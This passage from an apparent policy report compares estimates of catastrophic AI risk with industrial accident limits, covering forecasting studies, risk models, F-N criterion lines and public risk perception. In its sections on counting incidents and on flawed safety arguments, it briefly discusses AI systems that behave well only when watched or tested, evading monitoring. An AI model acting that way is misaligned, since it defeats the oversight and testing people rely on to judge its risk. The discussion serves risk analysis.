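Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but the tournament also had questions about the near future. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), FRI scored forecasts on the questions whose answers were known. The superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate overall. People who did better on these questions did not give noticeably higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than those who did worse. These results give a regulator no reason to prefer 0.4% to 3%, or the reverse.

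Both groups underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the median specialist had expected in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. On several benchmarks of AI ability, the specialists had given about a 25% chance to the results that AI systems achieved, and the superforecasters about 10%.

This is evidence against the lower figures, though not conclusive. Anyone who thought extinction was unlikely because powerful AI was decades away should now raise their estimate, but a mathematics medal gives less reason to do so to those who expected people to keep control of powerful AI. The tournament had no short-run questions that measured how well people control AI systems, so the scores provide little evidence about the step on which the two groups most disagree.

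### Estimates with steps in them

FRI's 2025 study of epidemics, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, is much closer to an engineering estimate. It defines the event as a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and it states the risk per year. FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how that risk would change under stated conditions. These are the experts' median answers:

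| Condition | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Without the new AI capability | 0.3% |
| AI matches a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| The same, with screening of synthetic DNA orders and safeguards on AI models | 0.4% |

The study's conditions make it useful to a regulator because they separate the hazard from the safeguards, as a plant's safety case does. The conditions can also be met. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but testers found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in April 2025. By the experts' estimates, the risk was then 1.5% a year, minus any reduction from existing safeguards.

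A 1.5% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people would meet one kind of industrial limit and exceed the other. It comes to 1,500 expected deaths a year, or a yearly risk of 1 in 5 million for each person alive, which is inside HSE's broadly acceptable band. But an accident with at least 100,000 deaths would be expected once in 67 years, 75 times as often as HSE tolerates accidents with 50 deaths at a single site. If the epidemic killed 20 million people, the individual risk would rise to about 1 in 27,000 a year.

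The experts still estimated the 0.3% and the 1.5% by judgement. They did not state the intermediate estimates, such as how many groups want to cause an epidemic and what share of them would fail in the laboratory.

SaferAI's late-2025 report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, sets out those steps for cybercrime. It contains nine risk models, each for a different kind of attack. Each risk model breaks the attack into stages and estimates the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage a success does. The researchers asked human experts, and language models playing the part of experts, how much an AI model with a given score on tests of hacking skill would change each quantity. They then ran simulations that drew values from the range of answers.

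In an invented example of such a model, 100 gangs each attack 20 companies a year, one attack in 100 succeeds, and each success causes $1 million in damage, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI increases the number of gangs by a fifth, and raises both the number of attacks per gang and the success rate by half, the yearly damage rises to $54 million. That is 2.7 times the original total, although no single factor rose by more than half.

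SaferAI's researchers found that AI made attacks more successful, faster and wider in reach, and that the balance among these effects differed by type of attack. Police, insurers and security firms record attacks and losses, so some of the starting values are based on counts, though incomplete ones. The estimates of AI's effect still depend on judgement. The results are also in money, and stating them in deaths would require modelling what happens to hospitals and power grids.

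Touzet and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, explain that a test score can't stand in for a risk because it measures a source of danger, like the quantity of fuel in the tank example. Risk also depends on who the attackers are, which targets they choose and how an attack leads to harm. They also criticise published AI estimates for ignoring how success at one step is linked to success at another. In the earlier example of a biological attack, each group had a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting through all five stages without AI, including a 10% chance of success at magnification and a 10% chance at formulation. If the groups that manage one of these two stages always manage the other, the overall chance rises to 1 in 2,000.

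SaferAI's cyber models are therefore the closest of the AI estimates to an engineering figure, followed by FRI's epidemic study. The estimates for loss of control are the furthest from one, although they dominate the comparisons with industrial limits.

### Counts that would narrow the gap

For misuse, most of the missing numbers can be counted, such as how many groups try to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid each year, and how far each one gets. Controlled trials can measure how much a model helps people with laboratory work, and testers can measure how often users get around its safeguards. Touzet and colleagues call for research that links laboratory tests of AI to real-world risk, which would mean checking whether a higher score on a hacking benchmark predicts more successful attacks.

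AI companies also have near misses. Constantin reports that Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. These intrusions are like a tank that overfilled but didn't ignite. If companies reported every intrusion and how far it went, an analyst could estimate the chance that somebody steals a dangerous model in a given year and compare that estimate with the next year's reports.

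Loss of control is harder to break into steps. A company could measure how often its AI systems take unauthorised actions, how often monitoring catches them, and how serious the missed ones are. If a system took such an action once in 10,000 tasks and monitoring missed one in 100 of them, a million tasks would produce one unnoticed case. But a capable AI system might behave well because it is being watched, and then the count would be lowest when the danger was greatest. The tank calculation doesn't have this problem, because a gauge doesn't change its behaviour when it is watched.

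Counts of AI incidents also go out of date quickly, because companies replace AI models within months, whereas they have used the same kinds of valve for decades. Christiano's 10% mostly concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so even a complete record of incidents with present systems would settle only part of it.

Forecasters could still test their assumptions. For each new model, they could predict in advance how often it will break its rules, how many attempts the monitors will miss and how much it will help a novice in the laboratory. Testers would know the answers within months. FRI's participants learned from such a question that their virology forecasts were off by at least five years, an error they could not have found by debating the year 2100.

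## Do accident limits extend to millions of deaths or to extinction?

Even if forecasters agreed on the chance of an AI catastrophe, a regulator would still need a limit to compare it with. Industrial limits mostly concern accidents with tens or hundreds of deaths. The obvious way to get a limit for larger accidents is to extend the lines on the F-N graph. Britain's line for a chemical site is F = 0.01/N, and Dutch authorities used a guide value of F = 0.001/N² until 2024.

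| Deaths (N or more) | British line, per year | Dutch guide value, per year | British limit divided by Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵) | 10 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 64 billion trillion (1.6 × 10⁻²³) | 80 billion |

Dividing one formula by the other gives 10N, so the disagreement between the two countries grows in proportion to the accident.

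The slope also determines how much of the tolerated harm can come from the largest accidents. Under the British line, accidents that kill 1,000 to 10,000 people may cause 0.023 expected deaths a year, the same as accidents that kill 10 to 100, and each further tenfold range of deaths adds the same amount. Extending the line from 1,000 deaths to 8 billion therefore triples the tolerated total, from 0.075 expected deaths a year to 0.23. Under the Dutch value, each tenfold range adds a tenth as much as the one before.

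Britain's two kinds of limit also conflict on extinction. The individual limit for the public would allow a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, while the extended line would allow 1 in 800 billion, which is 80 million times stricter. The superforecasters' estimate for AI, about 1 in 18,700 a year, is 43 million times what the line would allow. Even the lowest estimates from the same tournament, at about 1 in 80 million a year, are 10,000 times too high. All these estimates exceed the line whichever slope is used, but they are within the individual limit.

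There isn't much support for extending accident limits to millions of deaths or to extinction. HSE set its limit at only one point, 50 deaths, based on a decision about one place. Extinction would kill 160 million times as many people.

### Where countries stop the line

Limits already differ widely at 1,000 deaths. Ehrhart, Brooks and colleagues, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, collected them in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020). These are some of the upper limits, above which a risk is unacceptable:

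| Criterion | Accidents with 1,000 or more deaths, per year | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous goods | 1 in 10,000 | Communities near a road, railway or port |
| Britain, chemical sites | 1 in 100,000 | One site |
| Hong Kong | 1 in a million | One installation |
| US standard for liquefied natural gas | 1 in a million | One plant |
| Belgium | 1 in 100 million | One site |
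| Netherlands (former guide value) | 1 in a billion | One site |
| Switzerland | 1 in a billion | One site, or 100 metres of road tunnel |

The strictest limit is 100,000 times lower than the most lenient. Koessler and colleagues cite a range down to 1 in 100 billion, but the only one of these criteria at that level is a second Swiss line, below which a risk counts as negligible.

Some of these lines stop at a maximum number of deaths. Hong Kong regards any accident with more than 1,000 deaths as unacceptable, Belgium's regional authorities do not permit a site that could cause one, and the Swiss upper line stops at 10,000 deaths. Ehrhart and colleagues point out that such a ban sets the permitted frequency at exactly zero, which may be impossible to prove. Many other criteria therefore let the line keep falling as the number of deaths rises.

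A ban makes more sense for a chemical site than the difficulty of proof suggests, because a planner can limit how much chlorine the site stores and how many people live within reach of a cloud. If those limits are strict enough, an accident with 1,000 deaths is no longer physically plausible. An AI developer can't limit the number of people within reach in the same way. Touzet and colleagues' demand for a zero probability of the most severe AI harms amounts to the Hong Kong rule, but AI developers lack a planner's means of meeting it.

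### Two intolerable systems that pass together

Limit lines have a fault even at the sizes regulators designed them for. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that such lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. The proof of inconsistency, as Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate it, begins by measuring how intolerable a system is:

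v = the largest value of F(n) / C(n), over all numbers of deaths n

Here F(n) is the system's frequency of accidents with n or more deaths, and C(n) is the limit at that number. A system passes if v is no more than 1. Consistency requires that if two systems are each exactly at their limits, then the two together should be exactly at their combined limit. One counterexample is enough to show that the rule fails:

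| System | 10 or more deaths, per year | 100 or more deaths, per year | Limit | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an accident with 10 deaths | 0.1 | 0 | 1/n | 1 |
| B: an accident with 100 deaths | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1/n | 1 |
| A and B together | 0.11 | 0.01 | 2/n | 0.55 |

If both accidents were 50% more frequent, each system would have a v of 1.5 and fail, but together they would have a v of 0.83 and pass. This happens because v depends only on a system's worst point. A's worst point is at 10 deaths, where B is well below the limit, and B's is at 100, where A has no accidents. Two AI companies, one exposed to frequent small disasters and the other to rare large ones, could therefore fail separately but pass after a merger, even if neither company's models changed.

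Looking only at the worst point also hides the total expected deaths. According to Høj's *F-N Criterion lines*, a set of slides on the same criticism, any single accident on a line with a slope of −1 carries the same expected deaths. A site whose only possible accident kills 1,000 people, and which just touches the British line, has 0.01 expected deaths a year. A site that follows the line from 1 death to 1,000 is also exactly at the limit, but has 0.075 expected deaths a year.

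Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, or average harm. The analyst gives each possible accident a harm score, multiplies it by the accident's frequency and adds the results. This removes the inconsistency, because the total for two systems is always the sum of their separate totals. If the score is the number of deaths, the result is expected deaths per year. A regulator who especially wants to avoid large accidents can use a score that rises faster than the number of deaths, but then has to choose how much faster, which is much the same choice as the slope. If the score is the square of the number of deaths, extinction counts as 8 billion times worse than 8 billion separate deaths.

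HSE moved partly in this direction. Its guidance for chemical sites kept the line but told inspectors to prefer expected deaths when judging whether an operator has done enough, because research had questioned the mathematical weighting of large accidents. The consultancy DNV GL consulted 232 experts and officials on the transport of dangerous goods in Europe and proposed using several criteria together. According to Ehrhart and colleagues, expected deaths would determine which routes need detailed assessment, and crossing an F-N line would require people to look for ways to prevent a catastrophe.

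That is a fair reply to Evans and Verlander for a line that only starts an investigation, but a line that decides whether a company may release a model has to be consistent. Limiting expected deaths instead would still be strict, since HSE's figure of 0.075 a year for a whole site would allow only a 1 in 107 billion chance of extinction each year.

### One limit and fifty models

All the limits so far apply to a unit, such as a site or a ship, and how much risk a country tolerates depends on the unit chosen. The Dutch applied their transport limit to the most dangerous kilometre of a route. Ehrhart and colleagues object that this ignores the risk on the rest of the route, and that a limit that grows with distance rewards longer journeys. For natural gas on American railways, they recommend one limit for the whole route, from loading to unloading.

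AI has the same problem. Suppose ten developers each have five models in use, and regulators adopt the extended British limit of 1 in 100 million a year for an accident that kills a million people.

| The limit covers | Allowance for one model, per year | Worldwide risk, per year | Worldwide risk over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI in the world | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
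| Each developer | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 130,000 |
| Each model | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 27,000 |

A limit for each model lets a company increase its total allowance by releasing more models, and a limit for each developer lets it do the same by splitting in two. A worldwide limit prevents both, but somebody has to divide it among developers. Equal shares would allow a start-up as much risk as the largest laboratory. Shares based on revenue or computing power would favour the companies that are already ahead. If ten developers held equal shares and an eleventh appeared, the ten would have to give up part of their shares or the world would have to accept a tenth more risk.

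The table adds the models' risks, which is right only if their accidents are separate events. If all fifty models shared a flaw that made them fail together, the worldwide risk could be as low as that of a single model. Dividing the risk into shares would then mean little, because no developer could remove the danger by fixing only its own models.

Yearly limits are also hard to apply when most of the risk comes at launch, as in the single gamble on a powerful new system that Bostrom and Jones both consider. A launch with a 1 in 2 million chance of killing a million people would be 50 times the worldwide yearly limit, yet it would fit within what that limit allows over 75 years. A regulator has to decide whether a developer may use up decades of allowance in one day. Chemical regulators don't usually face this question, because a plant's risk is spread fairly evenly over its life.

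### Three in a million

Physicists have already had to consider how large a chance of destroying the world is acceptable. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos investigated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. According to an interview that the writer Pearl Buck published in 1959, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

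The figure is a poor precedent for an estimate. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) found no such probability in the Los Alamos analysis, or any basis for deriving one. The analysis gave physical reasons why a chain reaction in the air would not spread, and recommended more work because the argument was complicated. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary in 2000 that Compton had made the number up and that it was "far, far too large".

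It may still be evidence of what Compton thought acceptable in wartime for a weapon he believed the Allies needed. Kent notes that Compton never corrected the story and that it caused no controversy among the magazine's readers.

The next debate concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, New York, which began operating in 2000. Some people worried that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists replied with theoretical arguments against such particles and with evidence that the Moon has survived similar collisions, caused by cosmic rays, for 4.5 billion years. Two teams used observations like these to calculate upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe during the collider's ten-year life.

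One team's main bound on the risk was 1 in 50 million, which it called "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied this by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would authorise an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and that anyone averse to catastrophe should think the gamble at least as bad. The team's leader thought it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The other team had said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error. After Kent's criticism, it withdrew that claim and declined to say what level would be acceptable.

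Kent distinguished a bound from an estimate. The evidence from the Moon was consistent with a true risk of zero, and most physicists believed it was zero. His test was whether people would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound. The AI figures in the previous section are mostly estimates, so the people who gave them believe the risk is about that large. Comparing such an estimate with a limit is therefore more damaging than comparing a bound with one.

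Kent based an acceptable level on British nuclear waste policy, which limited the risk from certain accidents to 1 in a million a year. Such an accident would typically kill about five people. Lowering the limit in proportion to the number of deaths gives roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year for human extinction, or 1 in a million billion. This method uses a slope of −1 from a stricter starting point than HSE's, and the resulting limit is ten million times stricter than Russell's ceiling of 1 in 100 million.

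Kent's limit leaves out the benefits of research, and he accepted that a cost-benefit analysis might justify a less strict one. In that case, he said, scientists should argue that the risk is worth taking instead of calling it negligible. He answered the complaint that such limits would stop human progress by saying that nobody had identified the activities they would stop.

Another objection, that a new risk doesn't matter if natural risks are larger, is weak because a natural hazard that nobody can yet prevent is a poor reason to add another of the same size. The size of the natural risk is also uncertain. Kent cites an estimate of 1 in 100 million a year for the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across, which might well wipe out humanity. Russell's ceiling happens to be the same number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg put large impacts at about 1 in a billion a year.

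In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, applied Compton's example to AI by calling on companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a very powerful AI. He and his colleagues put it above 90% for a race to build artificial general intelligence. Unlike three in a million, which was the highest probability Compton would accept, Tegmark's constant is an estimate of the risk. A government that adopted the term would need both an estimate and a limit. The estimate here is more than 300,000 times Compton's limit.

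### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A physicist who had studied the Large Hadron Collider at CERN spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would create a dangerous black hole, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). But the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind such a figure is far larger than the figure itself.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

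P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in its argument is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in a million. The probability to act on is therefore about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

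A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists make serious mistakes too. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had neglected the reactions of one type of lithium. The fallout fatally injured a Japanese fisherman.

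The safety argument for RHIC also had a gap. Even if planets were often destroyed, observers would only exist on those that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was below 1 in a trillion a year, so the conclusion held, but nobody had known that when RHIC started.

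For AI, this limits how low a risk a developer can demonstrate. Suppose a developer's safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of extinction if it fails is at least 1 in 95 a year, as Hubinger estimates. The developer then can't show that the risk is below about 1 in 95,000 a year, whatever figure it reports. A risk of 1 in 95,000 a year would meet Britain's individual limit but not Russell's ceiling.

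More arguments help if they are independent, because the danger remains only if all of them fail. Two arguments of the same quality would bring the floor to 1 in 95 million, just above Russell's ceiling. Meeting the extended British line would take four. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider combined several arguments in this way. Physicists argued that black holes would evaporate, that those that didn't would probably be electrically charged, so their danger would already have been visible in nature, and that dangerous neutral ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see. Independent arguments are harder to find for AI, because a model that behaves differently when tested could invalidate several at once.

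When a report's risk figure is already close to zero, a flaw in the report could mean that the true risk is lower, but only slightly. The formula gives no reason to avoid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil, because without a plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world. Even if Ord and colleagues' method has only a 10% chance of being right, the 1 in a billion figure still rises to about 1 in 10 million.

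Correcting for a possible flaw in the argument barely affects large estimates, and might change 10% to 10.001%. It can lower very high estimates, though. Someone who gives Tegmark's argument an even chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 10%, arrives at about 50%.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) addresses a related worry, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a large enough harm justifies action at any probability, then anyone could stop anything by inventing such a harm. The paper's answer is that the probabilities people assign to AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of most specialists' estimates, but less clearly of those of sceptics, who may regard the whole scenario as invented.

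### What evidence can settle

Research could reduce several of these uncertainties. Experiments could show whether models from different developers share flaws, which determines whether their risks can be added together. Incident reports could improve estimates of how often safeguards fail, and outside reviewers could find errors in a safety argument before a launch. The tournament's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of 370,000 between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and evidence might narrow that range considerably.

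No experiment can determine the slope of a limit line, the cut-off, the unit to which the limit applies or each developer's share. The choice of slope alone changes the limit for extinction by a factor of 80 billion. All four are decisions about who should bear how much danger and for whose benefit, and governments have made them differently even for chlorine.

How much weight to give future generations depends partly on how long humanity would otherwise last. Kent supposes that it could last another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at a time, each living for 100 years. Extinction would then prevent 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the present population, and his limit would fall from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year. If humanity would otherwise last only 10,000 years, the limit would fall by a factor of 100. Scientists can say something about the threats from asteroids and the Sun, but hardly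 anything about how long people will avoid destroying themselves.

Whether the lives of future people should count at all is a moral question. Kent asked whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die, leaving a few survivors on a habitable planet. The number of immediate deaths would be nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes must value the people who would come later. Kent valued future lives as highly as present ones, and pointed out that Britain's guidelines on nuclear waste already promised future people at least as much protection as people alive now. He also thought policy should follow the majority's view, but nobody had established what that view was.

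Kent wanted governments to agree on limits on catastrophic risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and he wanted people with no stake in the experiment to judge whether it complied. At Brookhaven, the physicists who assessed the collider had also set the safety standard.

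## What makes a risk acceptable to the public

Kent wanted policy on catastrophic risk to follow the majority's view. Researchers have studied what risks people will accept since 1969, when Chauncey Starr published his answer to "how safe is safe enough?" Most of the early work came from debates about nuclear power.

### Starr's factor of 1,000

Starr inferred what people accept from accident records instead of asking them, because he assumed that society had reached a nearly optimal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. He estimated the benefit per person in dollars and the risk in deaths per hour of exposure for several industries and activities, and plotted one against the other.

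Chauncey Starr concluded that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, and that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with the same benefit, such as eating food preservatives. He also thought people use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks, which is similar to the reasoning behind minimum endogenous mortality.

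Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's data and got different numbers. Starr had based his cube rule partly on evidence that miners' accident rates rose with the cube of their wages. But a miner would have earned about $2 an hour for the work itself, and when Otway and Cohen subtracted that from the wage, the accident rate rose in proportion to the extra pay.

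For voluntary activities, the best fit had risk rising with the 1.8th power of benefit instead of the third. The line for involuntary activities had only four points: cars, airlines, electricity and natural hazards. Starr had placed the natural hazards point arbitrarily, because natural hazards have no benefit, and without it the best fit was roughly the sixth power. Because the slopes differ, voluntary risks can be 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones at only one level of benefit. At ten times that benefit, people would appear to tolerate 16 times as much risk from involuntary activities as from voluntary ones.

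The benefit estimates were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, while Otway and Cohen estimated at most $100 from the industry's output. Under the cube rule, a tenfold difference in benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks.

Otway and Cohen agreed that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk matter to people, but they disputed Starr's ratio and the idea that accident records show preferences. Starr took the near-universal use of cars as a sign that society had judged the risk acceptable. But real disposable income rose about fourfold while car use rose about sevenfold, so many people may have started driving because they could now afford a car. The same doubt applies to HSE's limits, which also derive from existing risks, although HSE's ratio between workers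 and the public is only 10.

### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, with Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and others, put Starr's question to 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. Each member judged 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power to home appliances. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item that seemed five times as risky got 50. They also rated each item's benefits, said how far its risk would have to change to become acceptable, and rated nine qualities of the risk, such as how voluntary or well understood it was, on seven-point scales.

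The participants thought the current risk was too high for most of the items, and saw hardly any relation between an activity's existing risk and its benefit. This is evidence against Starr's assumption that society has already found the right balance between the two. The participants would accept higher risks for greater benefits, as Starr had said. Voluntariness mattered, but so did familiarity, control, the potential for catastrophe and how fairly the risk was shared.

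Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* how closely some of these qualities tracked perceived risk among 95 laypeople.

| Quality | Correlation with perceived risk, comparing 30 hazards | Average correlation, comparing people's views of one hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Known to science | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Potential for catastrophe | 0.30 | 0.11 |
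| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Likelihood that an accident is fatal | 0.71 | 0.26 |

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Many of these qualities go together. Hazards that people consider voluntary also tend to seem controllable and well known, and hazards that threaten future generations tend to seem catastrophic. Slovic and his colleagues therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated scales with a few combined ones. In outline:

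1. People rate each hazard on every scale, and the researchers average the ratings.
2. The researchers calculate how strongly each pair of scales correlates across the hazards.
3. They look for a small number of weighted sums, called factors, that reproduce most of those correlations.
4. Each hazard gets a score on each factor, which is its position on a map.

With 18 qualities, two factors stood out. Dread risk combines feelings of dread with the beliefs that a hazard is uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal, unfairly distributed, hard to reduce and capable of global catastrophe. Unknown risk combines novelty, delayed effects, and ignorance on the part of both science and the people exposed. Slovic's 1987 article in *Science*, *Perception of Risk*, made the resulting map famous. Some hazards in its four quarters are:

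| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Dreaded | Coal mining, nerve gas, large dams, commercial aviation | Nuclear reactors, radioactive waste, DNA technology |
| Not dreaded | Cars, bicycles, power mowers | Microwave ovens, water chlorination, antibiotics |

A hazard's position on the map predicts laypeople's demands quite well. The higher it scores on dread, the riskier it seems to them, the more they want the risk reduced, and the more they want strict regulation to reduce it.

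Experts judged differently. Their risk ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of people each hazard kills in a year, while for three groups of laypeople the figure was between 0.50 and 0.62. These are some of the rankings, where 1 is the riskiest of the 30:

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Business club members | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
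| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Commercial aviation | 17 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

When Slovic and colleagues asked laypeople to estimate yearly deaths, the answers were fairly close to the technical figures, so ignorance of death rates does not explain most of the difference between public and expert judgments of risk. The laypeople meant something other than yearly deaths when they spoke of risk. Most of the public would therefore consider expected deaths per year, the unit in which an expert would naturally compare AI with flying, an incomplete measure.

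### Small accidents that alarm people

Limit lines measure an accident's severity by its number of deaths, N. Some analysts express scale aversion by modeling an accident's harm to society as N^α, with α above 1. Slovic and colleagues came to doubt that any such formula could work. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few if any later cancers, yet it led to stricter regulation and higher costs for nuclear power worldwide.

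They tested a different explanation, that people treat some accidents as signals of worse to come. They asked 21 women to rate ten invented accidents. Five came from familiar causes, such as a bus skidding on ice (27 killed) or a meteorite hitting a stadium (4,000 killed). The other five suggested that somebody had lost control of a technology, such as a steering failure in a new car model (3 killed) or genetic researchers catching a mysterious illness (10 killed).

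The women attributed more grief and suffering to accidents that killed more people. But the number killed was unrelated to how worried they would be, how widely they thought the media should report the accident, or how much money they thought should go into preventing another. Those answers depended on what the accident revealed about the hazard. The sample was tiny and the death tolls went no higher than 4,000, so the results can't show that people would be equally calm about millions of deaths.

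In a second study, 78 students considered accidents that each killed one or two people in 30 activities, and rated how far each accident would serve as a warning to society. The ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unfamiliarity and 0.92 with these two unrelated factors combined. They also had a correlation of 0.94 with the accidents' overall seriousness. So when the number of deaths is about the same, people take an accident more seriously if the hazard is both dreaded and unfamiliar.

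Slovic and colleagues concluded that policymakers should not rely on models based only on the number of deaths in an accident. If they are right, public opinion can't settle how steeply the tolerable frequency of accidents should fall as the number of deaths rises. HSE's literature review on scale aversion suggested much the same.

### Lyme Bay

On 22 March 1993, eight teenagers from a school in Plymouth, their teacher and two instructors set out by canoe across Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. Wind and waves swamped the boats, the activity centre running the trip was slow to raise the alarm, and four of the teenagers died. The year before, two former instructors had written to the centre's managing director to warn him that safety at the centre was inadequate. A jury convicted him and the company of manslaughter in 1994.

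Parliament then passed the Activity Centres (Young Persons' Safety) Act 1995. Under the regulations that followed, businesses that sell caving, climbing, trekking or water sports to under-18s need a licence, which depends on an inspection of how they manage safety.

Measured in deaths, the risk was low. Even if only 100,000 children had gone to such centres in 1993, four deaths would make an individual risk of 1 in 25,000, which is within Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. The accident was also far below the societal criterion of 50 deaths, so neither kind of limit would have required Parliament to act.

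The accident did have what Slovic and colleagues call signal potential. Parents had entrusted their children to a company that seemed competent, then learned that it had ignored a warning and that nobody had been checking it. The law addressed this by providing for inspections. In 2010 a government review recommended replacing the licences with a code of practice, but the scheme survived.

AI could follow the same course. An accident that killed a handful of people might lead to licensing if it showed that a developer had lost control of its system or ignored its own staff, even if the toll was far below any limit a regulator would set. A published limit on deaths wouldn't prevent that, and a developer that met the limit might get less credit than it expected.

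### How much the map explains

*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that the psychometric model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, that novelty matters little, and that researchers have measured dread badly. By contrast, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, found that nine standard scales explained 82% of the variation in the perceived risk of 1,004 hazards, including artificial intelligence.

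Both can be right, because they concern different kinds of variation. Hussain and colleagues averaged many people's ratings of each hazard and then compared the hazards. In the table above, the correlation between dread and perceived risk across hazards is 0.68, which accounts for 46% of the variation (0.68 squared). Across people rating a single hazard, the average correlation is 0.19, which accounts for under 4%. The scales therefore help to predict that the public will want stricter control of reactors than of bicycles, but they do little to explain why one neighbour fears the reactor and another doesn't.

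The evidence for the second factor is weaker than for the first. In the 1,004 ratings, the main component followed dread closely and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk, but novelty and ignorance of the hazard did not form a clear separate factor. *Public health crisis as a stress test* reports something similar for COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines, where the nine scales did not always group into dread and unfamiliarity.

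Another problem is that researchers choose the scales. When Earle and Lindell let people describe industrial hazards in their own words, nobody mentioned future generations, although people give them weight when a questionnaire lists them. Kent's figures show that how much future people count has an enormous effect on a limit for extinction, so a government asking for the majority's view would get a different answer depending on whether it mentioned them.

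A regulator could still put such qualities into a limit. Fischhoff, Watson and Hope proposed an index for comparing energy technologies:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x measures one kind of harm, and each w is its weight. Their example included deaths among workers, deaths among the public, illness, dread and unfamiliarity. The ranking of the technologies changed with the weights, and they regarded choosing the weights as a political decision that scientists have no special right to make. HSE already applies rough weights by setting a stricter limit for the public and placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer.

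### AI in perception studies

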